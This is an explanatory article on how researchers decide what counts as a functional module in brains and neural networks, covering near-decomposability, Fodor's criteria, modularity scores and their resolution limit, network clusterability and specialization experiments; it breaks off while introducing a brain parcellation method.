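# How to decide what counts as a functional module in brains and neural networks

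## What is being divided, and why the answer is not obvious

A functional module is a part of a system that does a distinct job. Neuroscientists look for modules in brains, and machine-learning researchers look for them in artificial neural networks, which are programs with many simple elements and adjustable connections between them. Both groups do this for much the same reason. A brain or a large network is too complicated to understand all at once, but if it can be divided into modules, people can study each one and then how they interact.

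The word "module" is common, but researchers have not agreed on what kind of part qualifies as one. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, found no universal definition, only the minimal shared idea that a modular thing breaks down into sub-entities. Kvalsund and Lepperød (2025), in *The Generalist Brain Module*, likewise describe the neural module as poorly defined in AI research. Researchers therefore use several rules, which can yield different numbers of modules and different boundaries for the same system.

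A unit is the smallest element considered here. In a brain, it is a neuron or, in scanner data, a voxel (a small cube of tissue). In a trained network, it is an artificial neuron. Units influence one another through connections of different strengths, which in an artificial network are numbers called weights. Each unit also has a level of activity, which changes from moment to moment. Connections in a brain mostly change slowly, with learning and development, and those in an artificial network usually stay fixed once training is finished.

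A list of parts and connections does not by itself explain how a brain or neural network works. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that neuroscientists have the full list of neurons and connections for one tiny worm, but that this was not enough to explain how the worm behaves. Recording single neurons is often not enough either. He, Achterberg and colleagues also count choosing a suitable unit of analysis among the open problems in understanding large AI systems.

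We also have to divide the task, which is what the whole system has to do, into sub-tasks. Reading a two-digit number involves recognising the left digit and recognising the right one, which can happen at the same time. Other sub-tasks have to happen in order. For example, a program that reads text in many scripts may first identify the script and then recognise the characters. Sun and Guyon distinguish dividing a task from dividing the network that solves it. We can divide a task in many ways, and the network may not have a separate part for each sub-task we list.

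### Wiring and jobs

"Modularity" refers to two properties that need separate names. Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's connections fall within groups of units rather than between them. The usual measure, the modularity score Q, is the share of connections inside groups minus the share expected by chance. Functional specialization is the degree to which a part serves one sub-task and not others.

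Modular structure and specialization can each occur without the other. Six units connected as two triangles, with a single connection between the triangles, are about as modular as six units allow. But if every sub-task needs all six units, neither triangle specializes in anything. If instead all six units are connected to one another with equal strength, and three of them are active only during one sub-task, those three are specialized even though the network has no modular structure.

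Most AI papers don't distinguish between the two. According to Kvalsund and Lepperød, people usually picture a module as a specialist with few connections to its surroundings. Their review covers networks that don't fit this picture, because they repeat one small module many times, in some cases with the same weights in every copy. Each copy has sparse links to the rest, so the structure is modular, but any copy can take on any role. A copy may settle into one function during a run because of the inputs it receives. In some of these systems, the copies swap roles when researchers shuffle the inputs. So a copy's specialty depends on its inputs as well as its weights, and may last only as long as the run.

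### Near-decomposability

The economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon set out the best-known structural account of a part in 1962. His example was a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions that insulate badly divide each room into cubicles. At first, the temperature varies widely across the building. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

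Simon represented this as a matrix. Let *r<sub>ij</sub>* be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* for each degree of difference between them. The rate is zero if the two cubicles share no wall, large if they share a partition inside a room, and small if they share a wall between rooms. If we list the cubicles room by room, all the large rates fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every rate outside the blocks is below some small number ε. A system with a matrix like this is nearly decomposable. Each block behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough.

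This definition is more explicit than those usually given for "module." One feature that matters for brains is that the investigator chooses the threshold, ε. Simon noted that in chemistry, a threshold just below the strength of a covalent bond makes molecules the parts. A lower threshold would keep weaker bonds inside the parts, making the parts larger. He did not consider this a defect, because he thought complex systems mostly consist of parts within parts. But the number of parts is undefined until someone chooses a level.

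The definition also depends on timescale. A room counts as a part over a few hours but, for most purposes, no longer does after a week. Some systems also have an element that does not fit in any block. Simon's example was consumption in a national economy, which has strong links to most of the other sectors, and he loosened his definition slightly to accommodate it.

More basically, rooms don't perform sub-tasks. Near-decomposability concerns the strength and speed of interactions, so a system could satisfy it perfectly even if none of its blocks had a sub-task of its own.

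### Fodor's marks of a mental module

The philosopher Jerry Fodor came at the problem from the side of the job. Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, declined to define his term. He offered a cluster of features instead, each a matter of degree, and counted a mental system as modular if it had them "to some interesting extent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out nine:

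- Domain specificity: the system handles a narrow range of subject matter, such as colour or sentence structure.
- Mandatory operation: it runs whenever the right input arrives. A native speaker cannot hear English as mere noise.
- Limited central accessibility: the rest of the mind receives the result and not the intermediate steps.
- Speed, which for Fodor meant about half a second or less.
- Informational encapsulation: while working, the system can consult only its input and its own store of information.
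- Shallow outputs: results that are cheap to compute and fairly general (DOG would pass, PROTON would not).
- Fixed neural architecture.
- Characteristic breakdowns: damage can disable the system and leave others more or less intact.
- Characteristic development: it matures at a typical pace and in a typical order.

Encapsulation mattered most to Fodor. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads that point opposite ways. The lines still look unequal after you measure them, apparently because the visual system has no access to what you now know. Encapsulation is easy to confuse with domain specificity. Samuels (2026) distinguishes them in *Modularity*, where domain specificity limits which inputs a mechanism can take in, and encapsulation limits what information it can draw on while processing them.

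Later writers shortened Fodor's list of nine marks. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2006 that the whole mind is modular, including reasoning. Because reasoning draws on information from many sources, he could not keep Fodor's strict encapsulation, and he required only that a system be unable to use *all* of the information outside it. This requirement is so weak that Fodor would have called such a system unencapsulated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carruthers ended up requiring just two of the nine marks: that a system can break down separately and that its inner workings are inaccessible. *Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) went further and treated functional specialization as the central point of calling anything a module.

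Domain specificity (though Carruthers dropped it), some restriction on access to information, and separate modifiability remain in general use. Fodor's list did not explicitly include separate modifiability, and the closest item on it is separate breakdown. Carruthers used separate modifiability in an argument about evolution, claiming that complex organisms need components that selection can alter one at a time. The philosophers Woodward and Cowie replied that many traits don't work like that. For instance, evolution cannot easily change the number of lungs without disturbing the development of left-right symmetry in the rest of the body.

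The psychologist Saul Sternberg turned the same idea into a laboratory test. *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules* (Sternberg, 2003) defines two parts of a process, A and B, as modules if and only if each can change independently of the other. To show this, an experimenter finds one factor that changes A but not B, and another that changes B but not A. The logic is close to that of a double dissociation, where damage to one place impairs one task, damage to another place impairs a second task, and each leaves the other task intact. Sternberg applies this logic to the parts of a single task.

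One of his examples is an experiment by Osman and colleagues. The side on which a stimulus appeared told people which hand to use, and whether it was a letter or a digit told them whether to respond at all. The experimenters used voltages over the motor cortex to estimate how long people took to select a hand and how long they took to decide whether to respond. Requiring people to use the hand opposite the stimulus lengthened hand selection by 121 milliseconds and the decision about whether to respond by only 3. Making letters and digits harder to tell apart lengthened the decision about whether to respond by 43 milliseconds and hand selection by only 2.5.

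That looks like two modules, but the sample was six people, and Sternberg warns that an effect of "2.5" here is compatible with a true effect as large as 15. By the same arithmetic, the hand rule could be slowing the go-ahead decision by up to about 26 milliseconds, which is more than half of the 43 milliseconds it should be negligible compared with. A claim of separate modifiability always depends partly on the absence of an effect, which is hard to establish with a small experiment.

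### A place or an occurrence

Osman and colleagues separated two stretches of processing that they could time. They did not need to know where in the brain either one took place, or whether the two used different neurons. Simon's rooms are the reverse case, since they exist whether or not any heat is flowing.

Sternberg complains that people often confuse processes with processors. A process happens over time, and a flow chart shows how processes fit together. A processor is a part of a machine, and a circuit diagram shows how processors are arranged. Samuels finds a similar ambiguity in the much older idea of mental faculties, which some philosophers took to be abilities and others the structures behind them.

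A module could be a place, which persists whether or not it is working, or a pattern of activity, which exists only while it occurs. The place view ties the module to tissue and has two versions. In the strict version, called strong localization, a system occupies fairly compact circuitry that serves nothing else. In the weaker version, the circuits of different systems can spread out and overlap.

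The choice affects how many modules we count. Sternberg describes an experiment by Kounios in which people listened to nouns and responded only to names of body parts. Kounios varied whether a word was related in meaning to the word before it, and how many times that earlier word had been repeated. Voltages from separate sources in the brain add up at the scalp, so if the two factors act on separate sources, their effects should add up with no interaction. Between 600 and 800 milliseconds after the word, the effects were 1.3 and 2.1 microvolts and the interaction was 0.01, with a standard error of 0.3. An interaction of roughly 0.6 is therefore still possible, although Sternberg thinks the standard error is probably an overestimate. The two effects also had clearly different distributions over the scalp.

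Between 400 and 600 milliseconds, however, the effects had similar distributions and interacted substantially. Sternberg comments that modularity appears to change over time.

Because anatomy doesn't change in a fifth of a second, someone who thinks modules are places can say that both populations of neurons were there throughout, and that the two factors didn't act on them separately in the earlier window. The voltages are also consistent with the view that modules are patterns, in which case the second window contained two modules and there is no evidence for two in the first.

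Deciding what counts as a module is difficult partly because it involves two questions. The first is which units belong to a module at a given moment. The second is what makes it the same module on another occasion or in another brain. A rule can answer the first question and be useless for the second. For example, Simon's matrix sorts the cubicles of one building into rooms, but it provides no way to match those rooms with rooms in the building next door.

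If modules are places, it is easy to identify the same module over time, because the tissue is the same. Matching modules across brains is harder, because two people share no tissue and someone has to decide which patch in one brain corresponds to which patch in the other. If modules are patterns, both comparisons need a standard of similarity, such as how closely today's activity must resemble yesterday's to count as the same pattern.

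Defining a module by its job lets us compare brains without matching their tissue, but it can hide differences in how the job is done. Fodor discusses faculties that people pick out by their typical effects, so the language faculty would be whatever machinery lets a person acquire and use language. He also describes two computers that run exactly the same programs, although one adds numbers in a single primitive operation and the other in a series of smaller steps. Both have an adder if we judge by the job, but only in the first machine is it a single component, and no test of inputs and outputs would reveal this difference.

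### Three units, eight moments

A small example lets us compare the different rules on the same facts. A system of three units performs two sub-tasks, P and Q, and an observer watches the units for eight moments. Sub-task P runs at moments 1, 2 and 5 and switches on units 1 and 2. Sub-task Q runs at moments 3, 4 and 6 and switches on units 2 and 3. Neither runs at moments 7 and 8. Each sub-task succeeds only if both of its units are on. In the table, 1 means on and 0 means off.

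| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-task running | P | P | Q | Q | P | Q | none | none |
| Unit 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 is on whenever anything is running, and both sub-tasks fail without it. Units 1 and 3 are never on together. P stops after moment 2, Q takes over, and at moment 5 the activity from moments 1 and 2 returns unchanged. The table alone does not determine how the three units are connected.

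How many functional modules does this system have, and does it still have them at moment 7?

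## Groups of densely connected units

One way to count the modules in a system is to ignore the sub-tasks and look only at the connections. We draw the system as a graph, with units as points and connections as links, and look for communities. A community is a group of units with stronger links to each other than to the rest of the graph.

### The modularity score

The modularity score Q subtracts the share of links expected by chance because a big group contains many links simply by being big. Newman and Girvan introduced the score in 2004, and Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it as:

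*Q* = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> [ *l<sub>s</sub>*/*L* − (*d<sub>s</sub>*/2*L*)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. *L* is the number of links in the whole network, and *l<sub>s</sub>* is the number with both ends inside group *s*, so *l<sub>s</sub>*/*L* is the group's actual share of the links. Every link has two ends, so there are 2*L* ends in total, and *d<sub>s</sub>* is how many of them belong to units in the group. If we cut every link in the middle and rejoined the ends at random, the chance that a given link would have both ends in group *s* would be about (*d<sub>s</sub>*/2*L*)². If links have different strengths, we add up strengths instead of counting links.

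The two triangles from earlier have six units and seven links, one of which joins the triangles. Each triangle has three links inside it and seven link ends, so its actual share is 3/7, or 0.43, and its chance share is (7/14)², or 0.25. The difference is 0.18 for each triangle, and Q is 0.36. Putting all six units in one group gives a Q of zero, because the group's actual share and chance share are both 1.

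Q only scores a proposed grouping. To find communities, an algorithm has to search for the grouping with the highest Q, but there are too many groupings to try them all. Six units can be grouped in 203 ways and ten units in 115,975, and a brain scan has thousands of voxels.

A greedy algorithm starts with every unit in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger raises Q the most. Merging groups *a* and *b* changes Q by *l<sub>ab</sub>*/*L* − *d<sub>a</sub>d<sub>b</sub>*/2*L*², where *l<sub>ab</sub>* is the number of links between them. A merger therefore raises Q whenever the two groups have more links between them than the *d<sub>a</sub>d<sub>b</sub>*/2*L* expected by chance. In the two triangles, the best first step is to merge the two units of a triangle that are not on the bridge, which raises Q by 0.10. Adding the third unit of that triangle raises Q by another 0.16.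 Once both triangles are complete, merging them would lower Q by 0.36, so the algorithm stops.

Greedy algorithms are fast, but an early merger can keep them from finding the best grouping. Simulated annealing can avoid this problem because it sometimes accepts a change that lowers Q. Fortunato and Barthélemy say it is more accurate but takes a lot of computation. They also warn that a value of Q means little by itself, because random networks can have a high Q by chance. The usual rule of thumb is that a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 indicates real communities.

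To apply the rule to the three-unit system, we need a graph, but the table of activity did not include connections. One option is to link two units with a strength equal to the number of moments when both are on. Units 1 and 2 then have a link of strength 3, as do units 2 and 3, while units 1 and 3 have no link. Grouping units 1 and 2 and leaving unit 3 alone gives a Q of −0.125. Keeping all three apart gives −0.375. The best score is zero, for a single group containing all three units.

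By this rule, the system is one community with no modular structure, although it performs two sub-tasks. This is partly because Q requires each unit to be in exactly one group, and unit 2 is used in both sub-tasks. Since the graph summarises all eight moments, the community also exists at moment 7, when nothing is running.

### The resolution limit

Fortunato and Barthélemy found a more surprising problem with Q in networks where the communities are obvious. A clique is a group in which every unit has a link to every other. One such network is a ring of 30 cliques of five units each, with one link from each clique to the next. Each clique has 10 internal links and 30 links join the cliques, so the ring has 330 links. Anyone looking at a drawing of it would count 30 communities.

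| Grouping | Groups | Links inside each group | Link ends in each group | Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each clique alone | 30 | 10 | 22 | 0.876 |
| Neighbours in pairs | 15 | 21 | 44 | 0.888 |
| Neighbours in threes | 10 | 32 | 66 | 0.870 |

The fault is in the score, which is higher for the pairs than for the cliques, so even a perfect search algorithm would end up with the pairs.

The merger rule explains why. Each clique has 22 link ends, so the number of links expected by chance between two neighbouring cliques is 22 × 22/660, or 0.73. They actually have one, so merging them raises Q. For a ring of *n* such cliques, the expected number is 22/*n*. With 20 cliques it is 1.1, and the natural grouping scores higher. Above 22 cliques it drops below one, and grouping the cliques in pairs scores higher. So whether two cliques count as one community or two depends on how many other cliques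 are in the ring.

This is the resolution limit, and it applies well beyond rings. Maximizing Q may merge two communities joined by a single link if each has fewer than about √(*L*/2) internal links. In a network with a million connections, that threshold is about 700, so two cliques of nearly 40 units each could be merged. If the communities have many outside links, the threshold can rise to a quarter of all the links in the network. Unequal sizes can also lead to merging. In a network of two cliques of 20 units and two of five, the partition with the highest Q merges the two small ones. *Modular structure of brain functional networks* discusses the problem for brain data, where small regions sit alongside large ones, and reports that several other community-finding methods have the same limit.

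*Detectability constraints on meso-scale structure in complex networks* argues that this is how Q is supposed to behave, not a defect. In a very large network, the number of links expected by chance between two small groups is much less than one, so even a single link between them is unusual. That seems correct as a description of the formula. But having more links than expected by chance is different from belonging together, so we should not expect Q to show which units belong together.

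One remedy for wrongly merged communities is to run the method again inside each community. *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) tried this on a ring of 24 five-unit cliques, where modularity is 0.8674 if each clique is its own community and 0.8712 if neighboring cliques are paired. In three runs from different starting points, the first round of splitting left several cliques merged, and the second recovered every clique. This produces two levels of grouping, and researchers still have to decide which level counts as the modules.

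Another remedy is to change the score. The Constant Potts Model adds up the links inside groups and subtracts a fixed penalty for every pair of units in the same group. Merging two neighbouring cliques gains one link and adds 25 new pairs, so it raises the score only if the penalty is below 1/25, or 0.04. Any penalty between 0.04 and 1 recovers the cliques, however long the ring is. Traag and colleagues proved that this model is "resolution-limit-free", which means roughly that the best grouping of a whole network is still the best grouping for any part of it made up of complete communities. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) argues that the name overstates what the property guarantees, because a method that returned each connected piece of the network as one community would also qualify, even though it would put the entire ring in a single group.

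The Constant Potts Model also requires someone to choose a resolution parameter, just as Simon's definition requires someone to choose ε. Q has no such parameter, but this is less of an advantage than it seems, because the size of the network sets the scale of the modules instead.

### Turning a trained network into a graph

Unlike the ring, a trained network does not start out as a graph, because its weights can be negative, its units have activity, and it has layers. Researchers have to decide what counts as a link and how strong each link is before they can look for communities in it.

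In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) studied a range of image-recognition networks. They linked two neurons only if they were in adjacent layers, and used the absolute value of the weight between them as the strength of the link. They left out the biases, which set how easily each neuron becomes active. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, they treated each filter channel as one unit.

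Instead of Q, they used a related score called the normalised cut, or n-cut. For each group, they divided the strength of its links to the outside by the total strength of all its units' links, then added up the results. Low values mean well-separated groups. The two triangles have an n-cut of 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29.

Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering to find groups with a low n-cut. The algorithm builds a matrix from the links and uses some of its eigenvectors to place each neuron as a point in space, so that neurons with strong links tend to end up close together. It then sorts the points into clusters, but the researcher has to choose the number of clusters in advance. Filan and colleagues chose 12 and found similar results for 4, 7 and 10, but not for 2.

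With 12 groups, the n-cut can't exceed 12. Before training, the simplest networks Filan and colleagues tested had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, so on average about 86 percent of a group's link strength went to units outside the group. Training usually lowered the n-cut. But unequal weights can produce apparent clusters by chance, so they also shuffled the weights within each layer, 50 times for most networks, and checked whether the trained network had a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies.

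The results depended on how the network was trained. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made simple networks more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Pruning, which sets most weights to zero, lowered the n-cut, but it didn't make small convolutional networks more clusterable than their shuffled copies. The large networks obtained from other researchers, which were trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. A medium-sized network usually wasn't more clusterable than its shuffled copies unless it was trained with both dropout and pruning.

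In one experiment, Filan and colleagues tested whether networks become more clusterable when their task divides into sub-tasks. They placed two handwritten digits side by side in each image. In one version, the digits were always the same and the network had to name that digit. In the other, the digits were chosen independently and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which should encourage it to process the two halves separately. Relative to shuffled copies of themselves, networks trained on sums were more clusterable than those trained on matching digits, as predicted, but they were not more clusterable in absolute terms. Filan and colleagues did not show that one cluster processed the left digit and another the right.

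An earlier version of the work had the title *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). "Clusterability" is a more careful word for what they measured, and each of the decisions behind the graph gives a reason to be careful:

- **Sign.** If two neurons always have the same activity and connect to a third with weights of +5 and −5, the third receives nothing from them. The graph shows two strong links.
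- **Scale.** Many networks use neurons that output their summed input when it is positive and zero otherwise. We can multiply the incoming weights and bias of such a neuron by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, and the network will compute exactly the same thing. Its graph will be different.
- **Layers.** Two neurons in the same layer never have a direct link, so they can only end up in one group through neurons they both connect to.
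- **Inputs.** A neuron with a very low bias may never become active on any input the network receives. Its links count as much as anyone else's, and the graph is the same whatever the network is doing.

Some AI safety researchers have concluded from problems like these that neither Q nor the n-cut can define a module, though either may be a useful rough indicator. They would rather measure the information that parts exchange while the network runs. The obvious measure is mutual information, which is how much one learns about one part's activity by observing another's, but it can be high even between parts that don't communicate. If one part of a network estimates the time of day in a photograph and another estimates the temperature, their activities will be correlated because afternoons are warmer than nights. A possible solution is to force one part into activity unrelated to the input and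 see whether the other part responds, though someone then has to decide which activity to force.

### Training networks to be modular

A different kind of training might produce clean communities if ordinary training does not. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, first checked how separate the clusters in an ordinary network were. Their measure, C, is the sum of the squared weights inside clusters divided by the sum of all squared weights in the layer. Squaring makes the sign irrelevant and gives large weights extra influence. With two clusters, a random division gives a C of 0.5. The best clusters they could find in a network trained on small colour photographs gave 0.6. This result is compatible with Filan and colleagues' finding that trained networks can be more clustered than shuffled ones, because groups can be better separated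 than chance and still have strong connections between them.

Golechha and colleagues then added a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that a higher C lowered the loss. They chose four groups of neurons arbitrarily before training and let training cut the links between the groups. This worked well on small problems. For example, a small network learned modular addition perfectly with every component completely clustered.

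Training the networks to be modular did not make their clusters more specialised. Golechha and colleagues tested this by switching off one cluster at a time, and by running the network with only one cluster on. In the photograph network, some clusters were both necessary and sufficient for recognising a category, such as trucks, but the clusters of an ordinarily trained network were about equally specialised. Neither version of a language model trained on chemistry questions had specialised clusters, and the modular version performed worse.

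The one clear benefit of modular wiring was that it made each computation smaller, though it did not give each cluster a recognisable function. Golechha and colleagues removed every connection that made no difference to recognising a given category, and an ordinary network kept on average 61 percent more parameters than a modular one. The links between clusters were less than half a percent of all parameters, so deleting them could not account for the difference. They suggest that clusters may have functions at a different level of detail from the ones they tested.

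*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) reports a different result for a task made of fully independent parts. The network received four numbers and had to compute a separate function of each. It had three fully connected hidden layers of 32 neurons each. A perfect solution could use four independent channels, but far more solutions mix the inputs in the early layers and unmix them later, and ordinary training finds one of those.

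They added random noise to each neuron's activity during training. With noise of the same size for every neuron, the wiring stayed mixed. When the noise grew with the neuron's own activity, as it does in real neurons, four separate groups appeared. To detect them, Qian and colleagues rescaled each neuron's incoming weights to a standard length, which addresses the scale problem, and grouped the neurons in a layer by the inputs they shared. (Grouping them by where their outputs go is also possible.)

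Their mathematical analysis suggests why the kind of noise matters. In a network with one hidden layer, the average extra error from noise is a sum over the outgoing connections. Each connection contributes its squared weight times the activity of its source neuron raised to some power. If the noise is the same for all neurons, the power is zero and only the squared weights are left. Mixing the channels doesn't change that total, so minimizing it doesn't favor separating them. With activity-dependent noise, the total also depends on how active each neuron is. Adding this activity-dependent total to the loss produced modular wiring without any noise.

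With this method, more noise gave cleaner groups but worse performance, and the number of training examples needed grows exponentially with the number of separate sub-tasks. The method also failed in a linear network, where each neuron's output is proportional to its input. Still, the groups here did match the sub-tasks, though a sceptic could point out that the four functions are unrelated, which makes this the easiest possible case.

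### Two modules and two digits

Most tasks have parts that depend on each other, but Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, used a task that needs very little communication. They built the densely connected groups themselves so that they could vary structural modularity and measure specialization separately.

Each of Béna and Goodman's networks had two groups of 25 neurons, which they call modules. Inside a module, every neuron connected to every other. Between modules, only a fraction *p* of the 625 possible connections in each direction existed. Each module received its own image of a handwritten digit. The correct answer was one module's digit if both digits were odd or both were even, and the other module's digit otherwise. To balance the task, Béna and Goodman trained the networks on this rule and on its reverse. The networks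 were recurrent, meaning that activity at one time step influences the next, and ran for two to five steps. Each module produced an answer, and the network's answer came from the module with the strongest output.

The efficient solution is for each module to recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit for odd or even, so the task seems to give specialization a very good chance to appear.

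Q is easy to work out for this design. For every 25² connections inside a module there are *p* × 25² leaving it, so the share inside modules is 1/(1 + *p*). Each module has half of all the connection ends, so the share expected by chance is one half. Subtracting gives:

*Q* = 1/(1 + *p*) − 1/2 = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*))

If a tenth of the possible connections exist, Q is 0.9/2.2, or 0.41. That is high, since the maximum with two modules is 0.5, and it also passes the usual rule of thumb.

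| Connections in each direction | *p* | Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.498 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.484 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.426 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.362 |
| 625 | 1 | 0 |

For functional specialization there is no standard score, so Béna and Goodman used three, each of which measures how strongly a module is related to a digit:

- **Probing.** Freeze the trained network, then train a separate small network to name a digit from one module's activity alone. A specialised module should reveal its own digit and not the other.
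- **Ablation.** Train one readout to name the digits from both modules together, then blank out one module and see which digit the readout can no longer name.
- **Correlation.** Show the network pairs of examples in which one digit stays the same and the other varies. If a module specialises in the digit that stays the same, its activity should be more alike across those pairs than across pairs in general.

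They chose the three measures to reflect three ideas from the philosophical literature, that a module does part of a larger job, that it can be modified separately, and that it is domain-specific. They rescaled each score so that 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. A module's specialization is its score for one digit minus its score for the other. The network's specialization is half the difference between the two modules' specializations, which reaches 1 only if the modules specialize completely in different digits.

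Suppose a probe of each module names that module's own digit correctly 95 percent of the time and the other digit 55 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time, so the rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.50. For each digit, the module assigned to it scores 0.44 higher than the other module, so the specialization of the whole network is 0.44. It would be zero if both modules carried both digits perfectly.

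Even when Q was above 0.4, the networks specialised only weakly by all three measures. These measures rose steeply only as Q approached its maximum.

Part of that steep rise comes from Q itself. Going from one connection between the modules to ten increases their capacity to communicate tenfold but lowers Q by only 0.014. Q stays above 0.4 up to 69 connections, which is a lot for a task in which each module needs a single bit from the other. Béna and Goodman note that the relationship is clearer when they plot specialization against *p* on a logarithmic scale. The experiment therefore supports the conclusions that a high Q does not ensure specialization and that Q is a poor guide to how much two groups can communicate.

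The networks that specialised most were not very good at the task. With the fewest connections, accuracy was about 60 percent, only slightly above chance, and it improved as Béna and Goodman added connections.

### What encourages specialization

Béna and Goodman then varied the inputs, the resources and the overall design. Specialization disappeared when they made the two digits more likely to be equal, because recognising one digit then reveals much about the other. Specialization became stronger when they replaced the digits with letters and drew each module's letters from a different set. Learning one set of letters gives a module little help with the other.

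Networks with fewer neurons in each module, or fewer connections between modules, also specialised more. When each module received only its own digit, specialisation depended mainly on the number of connections between modules, since information about the other digit could only arrive through them. When both modules received both digits, specialisation was much weaker and depended on the number of neurons. It appeared when a module was too small to recognise both digits by itself.

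Specialization also increased when each module's activity passed through a narrow layer of five neurons, and when both modules fed into one shared output. With separate outputs, one module often determined the network's decision, so it had to encode both digits and scored low on specialization.

Béna and Goodman point out that when one module decides and the other supplies context, this is arguably also a form of specialisation, and that their measures miss it. This affects the main result because the main experiment used separate outputs. Some of the weakly specialised networks in that experiment may have had a division of labour other than the one the measures test for, which is between left digit and right digit.

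### Specialization from one step to the next

In their last set of experiments, Béna and Goodman measured specialization at every time step in networks with separate inputs and a shared output. They controlled when the modules could start to communicate. Before that point, each module specialized in its own digit. If the modules had many connections between them, specialization fell sharply as soon as communication began and then stayed level. The images did not change, so the modules had little more to send after the first exchange.

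With noisy images, each time step brought new information about the digits, and specialization kept falling in networks with many connections. It fell for longer when the images were noisier.

In another experiment, the input started as pure noise and each digit appeared at a random time. Neither module specialised before a digit appeared. Once digit 0 appeared, both modules specialised in it. When digit 1 appeared, module 1 switched to it. For a while each module specialised in its own digit, then specialisation declined again as the modules exchanged information. Networks with more connections went through all these changes faster.

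The weights did not change during any of this, and the two groups and their Q are the same at every step. Some methods for brain data, by contrast, let the communities change over time. A module that specialises in its own digit at one step may have specialised in the other module's digit earlier, and may not specialise much in either a few steps later, so a description of what the module does has to include a time.

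It is uncertain how far this extends to brains or large networks, because these networks are tiny, the task is artificial, and they all learned by the same method. Béna and Goodman argue that if a fixed notion of specialization already fails in such a simple system, it is probably too simple for a complicated one. But they also accept that the simplicity of their networks may have prevented specialization from emerging. Q was their only measure of structure. They also looked for specialization only in the two modules they had built, so their measures could have missed a set of neurons spread across both modules that was doing one job.

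## Brain regions with borders, and whether the borders stay put

A community is a list of units that can be anywhere in the system. Brain maps instead usually divide the cortex, the folded sheet of tissue on the outside of the brain, into patches with borders, and each patch is a candidate module. On this view modules are places, and a module is easy to find again the next day only if its border has not moved.

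### Three ways to draw a border

The oldest way to draw borders between brain regions is to look at the tissue. In 1909 the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann published a map of the cortex based on the type and density of cells, with borders where their layering changes. These borders don't move when a person changes tasks, but they are hard to find in a living person. *Graph Theory Measures and Their Application to Neurosurgical Eloquence* notes that the method usually requires an autopsy and that many of the maps come from small samples. *Building connectomes using diffusion MRI* points out that researchers also simplify when they lay one of these maps over someone's brain scan, because they assume that a single layout fits everyone.

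Many borders between brain regions are unclear even under a microscope. The review *Structure–function relationships across scales* (Constable, 2026) finds that tissue borders are hard to place outside the primary sensory and motor areas. Anatomists have studied the cells and connections of the macaque brain extensively, yet at least six macaque atlases are in common use.

A localizer instead identifies a region by its function. It is a short test that finds the units that respond more to one kind of input than to a matched control. The best-known region found this way is the fusiform face area, which Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun called a module in the title of their 1997 paper. They showed 15 people photographs of faces and of assorted common objects, and used functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. In 12 of the 15, a patch of the fusiform gyrus,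 a ridge on the underside of the brain, responded more to the faces.

They marked this patch separately in each person and then ran new tests inside it. The new tests were necessary because, out of thousands of voxels, some will favour faces by chance in any one scan, so it would be circular to select the voxels that respond most to faces and then report that they respond to faces. In these tests, the patch also responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, and more to faces than to houses or hands.

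A localizer makes it easy to match regions across brains, since the face area in one person corresponds to the face area in another wherever exactly each one lies. The border itself depends on two choices. One is the statistical threshold, because a stricter threshold gives a smaller region. The other is the control. In the three-unit system, suppose we look for units that are more active during sub-task P than during sub-task Q. Only unit 1 qualifies, because unit 2 is equally active in both. If we compare P with the moments when nothing is running, units 1 and 2 both qualify. The first localizer finds what is special to P and the second finds what P uses, and P fails without unit 2. (Researchers have since applied localizers to language models, where the same choice arises.)

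Parcellation divides the whole cortex, or a large part of it, into parcels, patches whose points have similar signals, connections or tissue. Nobody has to name a function in advance. One widely used map, by Glasser and colleagues (2016), has 180 parcels in each hemisphere. It comes from scans of 210 adults and combines several kinds of evidence, including correlations between signals at rest, responses to tasks, and the amount of myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres. According to *Graph Theory Measures and Their Application to Neurosurgical Eloquence*, a machine-learning classifier used this evidence to assign points to parcels.

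### One parcellation algorithm, step by step

Hakonen, Dahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Individual connectivity-based parcellations reflect functional properties of human auditory cortex*, used a simpler method based only on signals. They scanned 30 people in a high-resolution scanner with voxels one millimetre across. Each person had two resting sessions of about 48 minutes on different days, plus one or two sessions of listening tasks. The algorithm first makes a map for the group and then adapts it to each person:

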